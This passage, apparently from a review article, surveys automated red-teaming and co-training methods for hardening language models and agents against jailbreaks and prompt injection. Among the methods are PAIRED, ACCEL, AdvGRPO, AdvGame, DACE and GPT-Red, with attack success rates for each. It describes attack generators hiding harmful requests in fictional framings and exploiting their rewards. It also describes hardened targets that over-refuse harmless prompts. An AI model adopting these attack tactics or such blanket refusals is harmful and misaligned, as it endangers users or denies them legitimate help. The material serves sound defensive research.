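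Long conversations are also harder to judge. A target may refuse the final request after revealing part of the answer earlier. One method's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 71.1% to 12.0% when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree.

In another test, repeated sampling from Crescendo's single strategy eventually reached about as many goals as XTeaming's list of different strategies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fixed strategy can still cover the space of attacks effectively, but they counted the goals reached rather than the failure modes found.

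Extra attempts also bring diminishing returns. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), ten attempts per goal reached every goal with one small target and 96% of goals with a larger one, and doubling the attempts added little. More resistant targets needed more attempts. A sensible plan is therefore to give every goal a few queries, then use the rest on goals the target has resisted. OpenAI's attacker GPT-Red uses its queries for refinement.

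### Rewarding regret

A generator can make cases more difficult by making them impossible. This problem is well known in unsupervised environment design, in which developers leave parts of an environment open, such as the position of the walls, and let a program fill them in. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) trained a generator to build mazes for a target agent that could see only part of the maze. The generator placed the agent, then the goal, then one block of wall at a time. If the generator is rewarded only for the target's failure, it can maximize its reward by walling off the goal. The target then fails every time, but these failures reveal no fault in it.

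Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent that attempts the same maze. The generator's reward is an estimate of regret, the gap between the best possible result and the target's:

regret = second agent's best score − target's average score

Suppose an agent that reaches the goal scores 1 minus 0.01 for each step, and an agent that gets lost scores 0. The second agent makes four attempts at a maze. It reaches the goal in 20, 25 and 30 steps and gets lost once, so its best score is 0.80. The target reaches the goal once, in 40 steps, and gets lost three times, so its average is 0.60/4 = 0.15. The regret is the difference, 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. In a sealed maze both agents score 0, so the regret is 0. It is also 0 in an empty room that both agents always cross in ten steps, because each scores 0.90.

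The generator is also rewarded for keeping its mazes simple, because faster solutions score higher. Suppose the target always fails to solve two mazes, and the second agent solves one in 10 steps and the other in 50. The regrets are 0.90 and 0.50, so the generator gets a higher reward for the easier maze. Once the target learns to solve that maze, the regret falls and the generator has to build a harder one, so complexity rises gradually as the target improves.

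PAIRED's mazes began with few blocks and short paths, and both the number of blocks and the path length grew during training. Placing blocks at random, or rewarding the generator only for the target's failures, did not keep producing longer passable routes. Route length is a better guide to a maze's difficulty than the number of blocks, since a sealed maze can have many blocks and no route. Dennis and colleagues also tested the trained targets on mazes designed by people. On the two hardest, targets trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials, compared with 10% and 0% for targets trained against the failure-only generator. Targets trained on random mazes never reached it.

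Regret reveals a solvable failure only if the second agent can succeed where the target fails. If neither agent has learned to use a key, both fail in a maze that requires one, and the regret is zero, just as in a sealed maze. The generator can also raise regret by treating the two agents differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems met their objectives in unintended ways, describes an unsuccessful attempt to use PAIRED for robot control. The generator could change the resistance of a robot's joints while the robot moved. It appeared to distinguish the two agents, applying stronger forces to the target and making the task easier for the second agent. This raised the measured regret without producing a fair test. A maze generator can't treat the agents differently in this way, because it finishes the maze before either agent enters.

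*No Regrets* (2024) works without the second agent. It scores a level (one setting of the environment) by its learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the target's success rate. The score is 0 if the target always or never solves the level, and is highest, at 0.25, if the target solves it half the time. In a navigation task, training on high-scoring levels produced more robust agents than training on levels chosen by existing estimates of regret. Choosing levels by the target's failure rate worked equally well if every level was solvable, but did poorly otherwise, because it favoured unsolvable levels. So a reward for failure can work well if something else guarantees that the cases are valid.

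*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models that write mathematics problems, code puzzles and software bugs. A good task is valid, and the model in training solves it only some of the time. This standard is sensible for choosing training material but less suitable for testing, because a valid case that the target always fails has a learnability of zero, even though it may expose the most serious fault.

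### Editing earlier cases

PAIRED's generator builds every maze from scratch and receives one reward when the whole maze is finished, so it is hard to learn which blocks mattered. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduces ACCEL, which edits levels that have already proved useful:

1. Begin with simple levels, such as empty rooms, and store those with high estimated regret.
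2. Pick a stored level and train the target on it.
3. Make a few random changes to the level, such as adding or removing blocks.
4. Run the target on the edited level without training on it, and store the level if its estimated regret is high.

Editing can make rare combinations much easier to reach. In the earlier example with five conditions, a random generator needed about 100,000 cases to produce all five together. If each added condition raises the score, an editor can add them one at a time, in about ten tries each, or about 50 in total.

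This works only if the partly built cases score well enough to stay in the store. ACCEL relies on small edits changing the regret only a little, but adding a locked door can change it a lot. A door that blocks the only route makes the maze unsolvable until there is a key, so ACCEL would probably discard a maze that gained the door first. Adding the key first keeps the maze solvable, but a key without a door has no effect on the score, so ACCEL would have to add it by chance.

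ACCEL did well in environments where levels could accumulate structure. On mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, much larger than any in training, its targets reached the goal 53% of the time, compared with 25% for a method that selected from random levels without editing them. Another experiment used a simulated robot that walked over stumps, gaps and rough ground. The researchers called a level extremely challenging if its stumps were high, its gaps wide and its ground very rough. The share of such levels in ACCEL's store grew during training, although ACCEL gave no reward for large obstacles or for novelty. Its target solved 12% of new levels of this kind, compared with 1% or 2% for targets trained with other methods.

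The edits also produced some variety. Three descendants of one maze looked alike at the start but required the agent to go in different directions. Even so, *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* suggests that larger environments may need a separate way to encourage diversity.

ACCEL edits levels at random rather than training a generator that could learn which changes help. Mead and colleagues found that methods based on random levels fail in larger environments, where useful levels are too rare. Their generator, DEGen, builds each part of the maze only when the target is about to see it. DEGen then receives a reward for that part based on what the target does next, which makes it easier to learn which parts were difficult.

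Mead and colleagues estimate regret from the target's own predictions of its final score. If the target predicts 0.7 when it stands beside the key and 0.1 a few steps later, it has probably missed an opportunity worth about 0.6, and the generator gets credit for that. Because the predictions can be too optimistic, they give a score of zero to any level that the target has never solved. This removes impossible levels, but also solvable levels that the target always fails.

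### Subtler bugs in software

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses increasing difficulty to train a language model to write software tests. The model tests code rather than another neural network. It reads a programming problem and a faulty solution, then writes an input and the output that a correct program should give. It earns rewards for giving the correct output, making the faulty program fail and following the required format.

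To find subtler bugs, a second language model writes more solutions to the same problem. The system looks for a solution that passes the generator's latest test but fails a set of tests written by people. That solution has a bug the latest test missed, so the generator trains on it next. In the version that worked best with a 7-billion-parameter generator, this search begins only once the generator can expose the current bug.

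Li and colleagues tried the trained generators on 911 faulty programs. A test counted as a success if its output was correct and it exposed the bug. The success rate was 14.4% for the untrained model, 34.0% after training on a fixed set of bugs, and 37.0% after training on increasingly subtle bugs. Reinforcement learning on the fixed set therefore accounted for most of the improvement. On the hardest third of the programs, training on the subtler bugs raised the success rate from 18.4% to 21.1%.

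Inputs that expose subtle bugs are often unusual, so their correct outputs are harder to work out. One experiment used a fixed set of bugs and rewarded bug-exposing inputs separately from correct outputs. Of the generator's inputs, 62.6% would have exposed the bug if paired with the correct output, but the generator gave the correct output for only 44.7% of its tests. The share of tests with both a bug-exposing input and a correct output was 30.1%, almost the same as with two other reward schemes. Pushing the generator towards harder inputs produced more invalid tests and hardly any more useful ones.

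In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, the target network judges whether each step of a piece of reasoning is correct. The generator changes a correct step into an incorrect one that the target will still accept. As the target gets better at catching errors, the generator learns to make subtler ones, so the cases can become more difficult without getting longer.

### One goal or many

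In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), the attacks were simpler and exploited the reward more often when the generator had a single goal. For the single-goal experiments, researchers at Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one goal at a time. One goal was to get the target to write malware, and the oracle was a program that looked for code in the response. Some attacks asked for a script without saying what it should do, and the oracle could count the resulting code as a success even if it was harmless.

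The researchers then trained the model on 15 goals, using a judge model that followed a checklist for each goal. The trained model wrote more complex attacks, which gave the target a role to play and more detailed instructions. Its attacks succeeded 85% of the time on the training goals, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On six other goals, they succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21%.

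Training on many goals may have helped, but the researchers changed the oracle at the same time, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. They also judged complexity by reading examples rather than measuring it. Some of the test cases' structure came from the generator's instructions, which supplied a specific example of the goal and a way to disguise the request.

More complex attacks were not necessarily more varied. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied, on average, than those of the best trained models. Among the trained models, though, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks.

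The researchers also tried a diversity reward, which favoured attacks that differed from a set written by the untrained model. In one setting, the success rate fell slightly on the training goals and rose on the others, and the successful attacks were more varied than the untrained model's. In another setting, training collapsed and the generator rarely succeeded. The two settings differed in the target, the judge and the length of training, and the researchers ran each only once, so it is unclear why the results differed. The reward compares each new attack with the untrained model's set but not with other new attacks, so a generator could earn it by repeating a single attack unlike any in that set.

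### Reducing a failing case

A complex case that makes the target fail may contain many parts that have nothing to do with the failure. Testers can find the parts that matter by reducing the case to its smallest failing form:

1. Remove one part, such as a sentence, a turn or a shadow.
2. Check that the case is still valid, work out the correct answer again, and run the target.
3. If the target still fails in the same way, leave the part out. Otherwise, put it back.
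4. Continue until removing any remaining part makes the failure disappear.

Suppose a classifier misreads a picture of a tilted road sign in rain, half in the shadow of a lorry. It still misreads the sign with the rain and tilt removed, but reads it correctly once the shadow is gone, so the shadow alone caused the failure. If the failure had required both rain and shadow, removing either would have fixed it, and both would have stayed in the reduced case. Reducing a case therefore shows how many conditions must hold together to cause the failure, however large the original case was.

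Reduction can also show that cases which look different share one failure mode. The leap-year questions about a loan, a school timetable and a course of medicine all become the same short question about the end of February when the stories are removed. The other generator's ten questions, which shared most of their wording, would reduce to three different forms, one for each cause. Embedding distance had ranked the leap-year questions as the more diverse set. Reduction would also quickly remove the irrelevant questions that RL-Hammer put in front of the same injection.

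Turns in a conversation can be unnecessary too. *M2S* (2025) notes that conversations written by people had succeeded over 70% of the time on a standard benchmark, while automated single messages had single-digit success rates against strong defences. It reports that condensing conversations into single messages narrowed this gap. When the condensed version still works, the target's failure didn't depend on several turns, and a single message could have exposed it with fewer queries.

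Reducing a case with ten parts takes at least ten queries, so reducing 200 such cases would take 2,000, a fifth of the budget in the earlier example. Removing large blocks first can save some of these. But a language model may fail on a case only some of the time, and if it happens to pass after an irrelevant part is removed, that part can look necessary. If the model fails half the time, running each version five times lowers the chance of seeing only passes to 3%. It also raises the total to 10,000 queries, the whole budget, so testers may have to reduce only a sample of the cases.

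The result can depend on the order in which testers remove the parts. If a picture has both snow and low sun, and either alone is enough to make the classifier fail, removing the snow first leaves low sun as the apparent cause, and reversing the order leaves snow. Repeating the reduction in a different order can reveal both causes.

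## Training the target alongside the generator

Developers usually want to repair the failures they find, and every repair changes what the generator should look for next. Co-training updates both networks, making the generator more likely to produce successful cases and the target less likely to respond badly to them. *MAGIC* (2026) alternates between the networks, freezing one while training the other. OpenAI ran a slower version of this loop on its Atlas browser agent in 2025, prioritizing attacks that still worked.

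Repairing one failure mode is meant to push the generator to another. In the earlier example with three failure modes, the best generator's output at β = 0.1 was 81% A, 15% B and 4% C. If the developer repairs A, the reward for A drops to zero, and the same formula gives 77% B and 21% C. Repairing B as well raises C to 89%. Successive repairs would therefore bring out all three modes, even though one dominates the output at a time. But this works only if the generator still produces some B and C when A is repaired. A generator that produces only A would then score zero on every case, and only the KL penalty could change its output.

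*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes joint training in Self-RedTeam, a method that uses one language model as both generator and target. A reward model scores each response from −1 to 1. The target is trained to raise the average score, and the generator is trained to lower it. A plain refusal scores 0.

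At a Nash equilibrium, neither the generator nor the target can do better by changing its strategy alone. The target could always refuse, so its average score must be at least 0. If any prompt led to a negative score, the generator could write only that prompt and push the average below 0, which contradicts the equilibrium. Every prompt must therefore lead to a safe response, meaning one that scores at least 0.

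The proof assumes that training reaches the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues call difficult in practice. "Safe" means only that the reward model rates the response as safe. A target that refuses every prompt also satisfies the guarantee, since each refusal scores 0.

Their experiments partly support this hope. GPT-4o sorted attacks from two generators using a list of 35 tactics. When the target was frozen, 86.3% of the attacks used the same tactic. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6 instead of 1.9. Attacks were also less valid with the frozen target, because the generator's rewrites increasingly lost the intent of the original requests. In Tava's comparison with a frozen target, co-training helped only temporarily, so the effect probably depends on the setup.

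### When the target wins too early

Refusing a clumsy attack is easier than inventing a good one. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that the target dominates when neither network has been trained beforehand. Almost every attack then scores near zero, and GRPO gives the generator no learning signal when all the scores in a group are equal. Training the generator alone first helps it produce attacks that the target fails on.

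The target's training can also have too little signal to learn from. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on about 800 plainly harmful requests and 800 rewrites of such requests by a generator. At first the model refused nearly all the plain requests and complied with nearly all the rewrites, so its responses to any one prompt usually got similar scores, which gave GRPO little to learn from. GRPO still raised the share of rewrites it refused from 0% to 48%. To raise it further, the researchers sampled many responses to each rewrite and trained the model to imitate the best refusals. If none of the responses to a rewrite was a refusal, they used one written by another model.

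### Old tricks that work again

A target that trains only on the latest attacks may lose its resistance to earlier ones, and the generator can then reuse them. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a similar cycle in models that write and solve their own reasoning questions. If a method enforces variety only within the current batch, the model writing the questions can repeat old kinds in later rounds.

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures forgetting by taking the attacks that beat an earlier version of the target and calculating how much their average success rate has risen since. This can miss cases where the target learns to resist an attack and then becomes vulnerable to it again. If an attack works 80% of the time at step 100, never at step 200 and 70% of the time at step 300, comparing step 300 with step 100 shows no forgetting, because 70% is below 80%.

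Their remedy is to store successful attacks and mix some into later training. For each stored attack, the program counts successes *s* and refusals *f*, and estimates the danger as

(1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*)

A new entry has one success, so its estimate is 2/3. At the start of each round, the program multiplies the counts of successes and refusals by 0.9, because old results are less reliable once the target has changed. If the target refuses the attack in the next round, the counts become 0.9 and 1, and the estimate falls to 0.49. A second refusal lowers it to 0.38. The program discards an attack when the estimate is below 0.45 and the counts add up to more than 2, so it drops a new attack after two refusals in a row but not after one, which could be luck. When Yu and colleagues tested each version of the target on attacks from earlier generators, the failure rate never exceeded 1.88%.

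DACE also rewards the generator for filling neglected cells in a grid of 12 risks by 10 styles. Near the end of training, its attacks reached 88% of the cells, compared with 46% for *MAGIC*. But the entropy of its attacks across cells was only slightly higher, at 3.457 compared with 3.382. These values are equivalent to about 32 and 29 equally used cells, so many of the extra cells must have held very few attacks.

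### A target that refuses everything

A model can avoid giving harmful answers by refusing to answer anything. Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, another hardening method, on Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful responses almost disappeared, but the model went from answering 92.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest to answering 0.4%. XSTest contains safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about killing a computer process.

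Co-training methods therefore usually include ordinary requests. In Self-RedTeam, half of the requests that the generator rewrites are harmless. If the target refuses one of these, it loses points and the generator gains points.

A target trained alongside a generator can answer ordinary requests and still refuse harmless ones that look like attacks. The target that Markasserithodi and colleagues trained refused none of 100 everyday prompts, but it answered only 44.4% of XSTest's safe prompts and 8% of harmless requests set in games or fiction. Their generator had settled on fictional framings, so the target learned to refuse requests that used them. The researchers defend this trade-off because role-play is common in real jailbreaks, but they concede that the target responds to the framing rather than to what the user wants.

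Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that if the generator's reward is the negative of the target's, the generator can succeed by making the target produce gibberish. Their method, AdvGame, instead rewards the generator when the target answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so gibberish is not rewarded.

*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) extends co-training to agents that use tools. Its generator writes the user's request, the tools and what the tools return. The generator's reward is the negative of the target's average reward. Because the target's reward includes usefulness, such a generator could earn a high reward by setting a task that no agent could finish, unless tasks are checked for validity.

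### AdvGRPO

Microsoft researchers developed AdvGRPO, the method whose narrowing Tava set out to reproduce. They first train the generator alone against GPT-4.1. They then co-train it with the target, Qwen2.5-7B, switching between the two networks every ten steps.

Half of the target's training prompts are attacks and half are ordinary requests. On an attack, the target's score is 1 minus the generator's. On an ordinary request, a judge rates the response's relevance and its detail, each from 0 to 10, and the target's score is the product of the two ratings divided by 100. A good answer might get 9 × 7/100 = 0.63, while a refusal gets close to 0 because it has almost no detail.

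The generators were already strong before co-training. These are their failure rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 as the target.

| Generator | Form of attack | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | One message | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Up to five turns | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | One message | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Up to five turns | 60.0% | 91.0% |

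The trained 14-billion-parameter generator also succeeded against three models it had never trained against, with success rates of 61% to 69% for single messages and 82% to 89% for conversations. Extra turns also helped the untrained model, raising its rate from 33% to 60%. Removing a model's refusals without training it as an attacker did not help much, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B modified this way succeeded only about 14% of the time.

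To find out which parts of co-training mattered, the researchers changed one at a time and ran each version with three random seeds. Skipping the generator's early training raised the target's average failure rate on WildJailbreak, a large set of jailbreaks, from 21.8% to 32.1%. Results without that training had a standard deviation of 17 points between seeds, so three runs can't establish the size of the effect. Adding the judge's scores together before normalising them, instead of normalising each separately, raised the average failure rate to 30.4%. Switching between the two networks at every step left it nearly unchanged, at 22.9%.

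Co-training did not keep the attacks varied. In a separate comparison of generators trained alone, almost every attack presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel. The researchers applied an entropy bonus, adapted from Yin and colleagues, to the first five tokens, where an attack usually sets out its approach. The bonus raised the average embedding distance from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered the failure rate from 84% to 73%. The attacks now mentioned documentaries and training courses as well as novels, but they still hid the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. A slightly larger bonus produced incoherent text. A second method, which balances updates that raise entropy against those that lower it, barely changed either variety or the failure rate.

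The repaired target also resisted attacks from other sources less well. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that internet users wrote, its failure rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%, while on WildGuardTest it fell from 23.7% to 1.7%. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests that the narrow range of training attacks may be a reason, but does not test this.

Markasserithodi and colleagues come closer to testing whether variety helps. They ran their repair procedure twice, once with their generator's attacks and once with attacks from PAIR, a method that rewrites a message after each refusal. They measured the results with a score that combines how often attacks work with how specific and convincing the responses are. Across five attack methods, repair with their generator's attacks lowered the score by an average of 43.2%, and repair with PAIR's lowered it by 28.6%. The choice of training attacks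 clearly matters, but their generator had also converged on fiction, so variety may not explain the difference.

### Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO on one target

Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both the generator and the target, which saves memory. AdvGame updates two separate models together, while AdvGRPO trains its two models in turns. Paulus and colleagues argue that sharing weights defeats the purpose of the training, because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a target.

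All three methods have hardened Qwen2.5-7B. *Learning to Attack and Defend* takes its figures for the other two methods from Paulus and colleagues, whose measurements of the original model differ considerably from its own. The table therefore compares each method's results with the same team's measurements of the original model.

| Test | Original, measured by Paulus and colleagues | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Original, measured by Microsoft | AdvGRPO |
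|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, failures | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 18.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, failures | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 85.9% | 21.2% |
| DAN, failures | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 39.3% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest, failures | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 23.7% | 1.7% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 99.2% | 88.8% |

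AdvGame had the largest proportional drop on all four attack sets, though its lead over AdvGRPO was small on WildGuardTest. AdvGRPO's apparent advantage on XSTest disappears in this comparison because both methods left the target's score on harmless prompts within two points of the original. For Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues found that DAN failures fell from 39.0% to 22.2%, while Paulus and colleagues found no change.

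AdvGame's success depends more on how its training data are produced than on training the generator. When Paulus and colleagues let the generator learn only the required format, the target's failure rate rose from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak. AdvGame normally generates attacks and responses using a running average of each model's recent weights. When it used the latest weights instead, the failure rates were 19.9% on HarmBench and 49.5% on WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without averaging, each model overfits to the other's most recent changes.

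Paulus and colleagues also tried replacing their own training method, which learns from a judge's choice between two responses, with GRPO. Training was unstable, and the target failed on 14.9% of HarmBench. AdvGRPO's stable runs show that the instability isn't inevitable, and the researchers acknowledge that better rewards or settings might fix it.

### GPT-Red and its many targets

A generator with a single target can specialise in that target's quirks. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) notes that developers of game-playing systems reduce cycling and narrow strategies by training against a mixture of opponents. Wallace and colleagues did this with GPT-Red, using about as much computation as for OpenAI's recent production models at the same stage of training. Each round has seven steps:

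1. Choose a target model and an environment, such as a conversation with some files.
2. Choose a place for the attack, usually something a tool returns, and a goal, such as leaking a password.
3. Let the generator try drafts on the target and submit a final attack. Discard the drafts.
4. Check that the attack and environment are valid. An invalid attack scores 0.
5. Insert the attack and let the target continue its task.
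6. Score the generator on whether the attack achieved its goal, and the target on whether it resisted and finished the user's task.
7. Update both models.

The checks in step 4 limit the generator to what a real attacker could control. It may change one tool response or a few unprotected files, but not the user's instructions to the agent. Programs and language models check the format and sometimes the length. For jailbreaks, they also reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only require the target to translate it.

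Some unfair test cases still got through in related experiments. In one, the target was told not to use special symbols and then asked to reply in Chinese. The checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their generators often used such ambiguous prompts.

In early experiments with one target, the generator often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Generators trained against targets that didn't learn were also more prone to collapse, and did worse on unfamiliar targets. Training against several targets with different strengths rewards the generator for finding each one's weakness. Suppose the generator faces three targets equally often, and each has one unrepaired failure mode, A in the first, B in the second and C in the third. A generator that writes only A can succeed at most a third of the time. GPT-Red can try drafts on the target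 first, so it can find out which failure mode that target has and use it.

There is little measured evidence of greater diversity. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen targets, then tried the attacks that had beaten each target on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the generator had learned to adapt to its target. But they would also fail to transfer if it had learned only one approach for each target. The researchers report no diversity score comparing training against one target with training against many, and they base their view that GPT-Red's attacks vary even within one environment on reading the attacks.

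Better evidence against cycling comes from a test that paired generators and targets from different stages of one run. Later generators were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the target. A generator that had only returned to earlier attacks would have done worse against some of those versions.

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. Some of the gap comes from GPT-Red's ability to practise on the target. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had to write one attack without trying it first, and much better when it could try drafts. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

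### Failure rates against a familiar generator

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are placed in the user's own message. This low failure rate could mean that the model has become robust to such attacks in general, or that it has learned to resist only GPT-Red's.

Yu and colleagues provide a way to separate the two. They tested generators on the targets from two co-training runs and on four models that neither side had trained with.

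| Generator | Four unfamiliar targets, average | *MAGIC*'s target | DACE's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| *MAGIC*, after 300 steps | 14.3% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| DACE, after 300 steps | 67.7% | 16.3% | 5.3% |

*MAGIC*'s target failed on only 3.8% of its own generator's attacks, but the generator had become weak. Its average success rate against unfamiliar targets was 43.9% after 150 steps, but by step 300 it had fallen below that of a model with no training as an attacker. DACE's generator succeeded twice as often as the untrained model against unfamiliar targets but only half as often against its own target, so that target had become resistant to this generator in particular. In both runs, the untrained model broke the target more often than the generator that had trained with it. Yu and colleagues developed DACE, so their comparison with *MAGIC* is not neutral,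 but their figures for DACE's own target show the same problem.

The gap is wider against stronger outside attacks. On HarmBench, DACE's targets failed on between 1.6% and 3.4% of attacks from the generator at the same stage of training. The hardened Qwen2.5-7B failed 42.8% of the time against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker from another group, and on 79.1% of goals in multi-turn conversations. The multi-turn attacker had ten strategies for each goal and needed only one to work, which accounts for part of the difference, but individual strategies still worked 37.5% of the time. Self-RedTeam's version of the same model failed 80% of the time in a similar multi-turn test.

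A target can be more vulnerable to the generator it trained with than to outside attackers. AdvGame's generator, with ten attempts per goal, broke its own target 11.3% of the time, more often than two outside methods that write readable text (7.2% and 10.0%). A third outside method, GCG, succeeded 25.3% of the time. GCG uses the target's gradients to build unreadable strings, whereas AdvGame had trained only on natural language. Results from one attacker can't substitute for results from the others, so testers need held-out attackers that work in different ways, with enough attempts to be a serious threat.

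GPT-5.6's results also depend on the test. Against GPT-Red on the competition scenarios, its failure rate was below 4%. It resisted all the human attacks from the competition after the researchers corrected a grading error. On attacks and settings that OpenAI had deliberately kept out of training, its failure rate ranged from 11% to just under 50%. Those rates are far above 0.05%, though the higher ones partly reflect a harder test, since OpenAI chose some of the attacks because they had worked best before, and errors in the labels keep any model from a perfect score.

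The 0.05% is also a rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and some goals may be unreachable however often the attacker tries, so we can't tell from the rate alone how many goals a persistent attacker would achieve.

GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI used it to harden GPT-5.6. It could try drafts on the new model, but its weights had never adapted to that model's defences. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested a hardened program for the board game Go against an adversary that had adapted to it. The researchers alternated between training the program and training an adversary to beat it. After several rounds, they trained one more adversary against the final program, and it still found a way to win. The equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would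 be to train a new generator against the finished model, preferably by people outside OpenAI, since all these figures come from the company's tests of its own system. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved".
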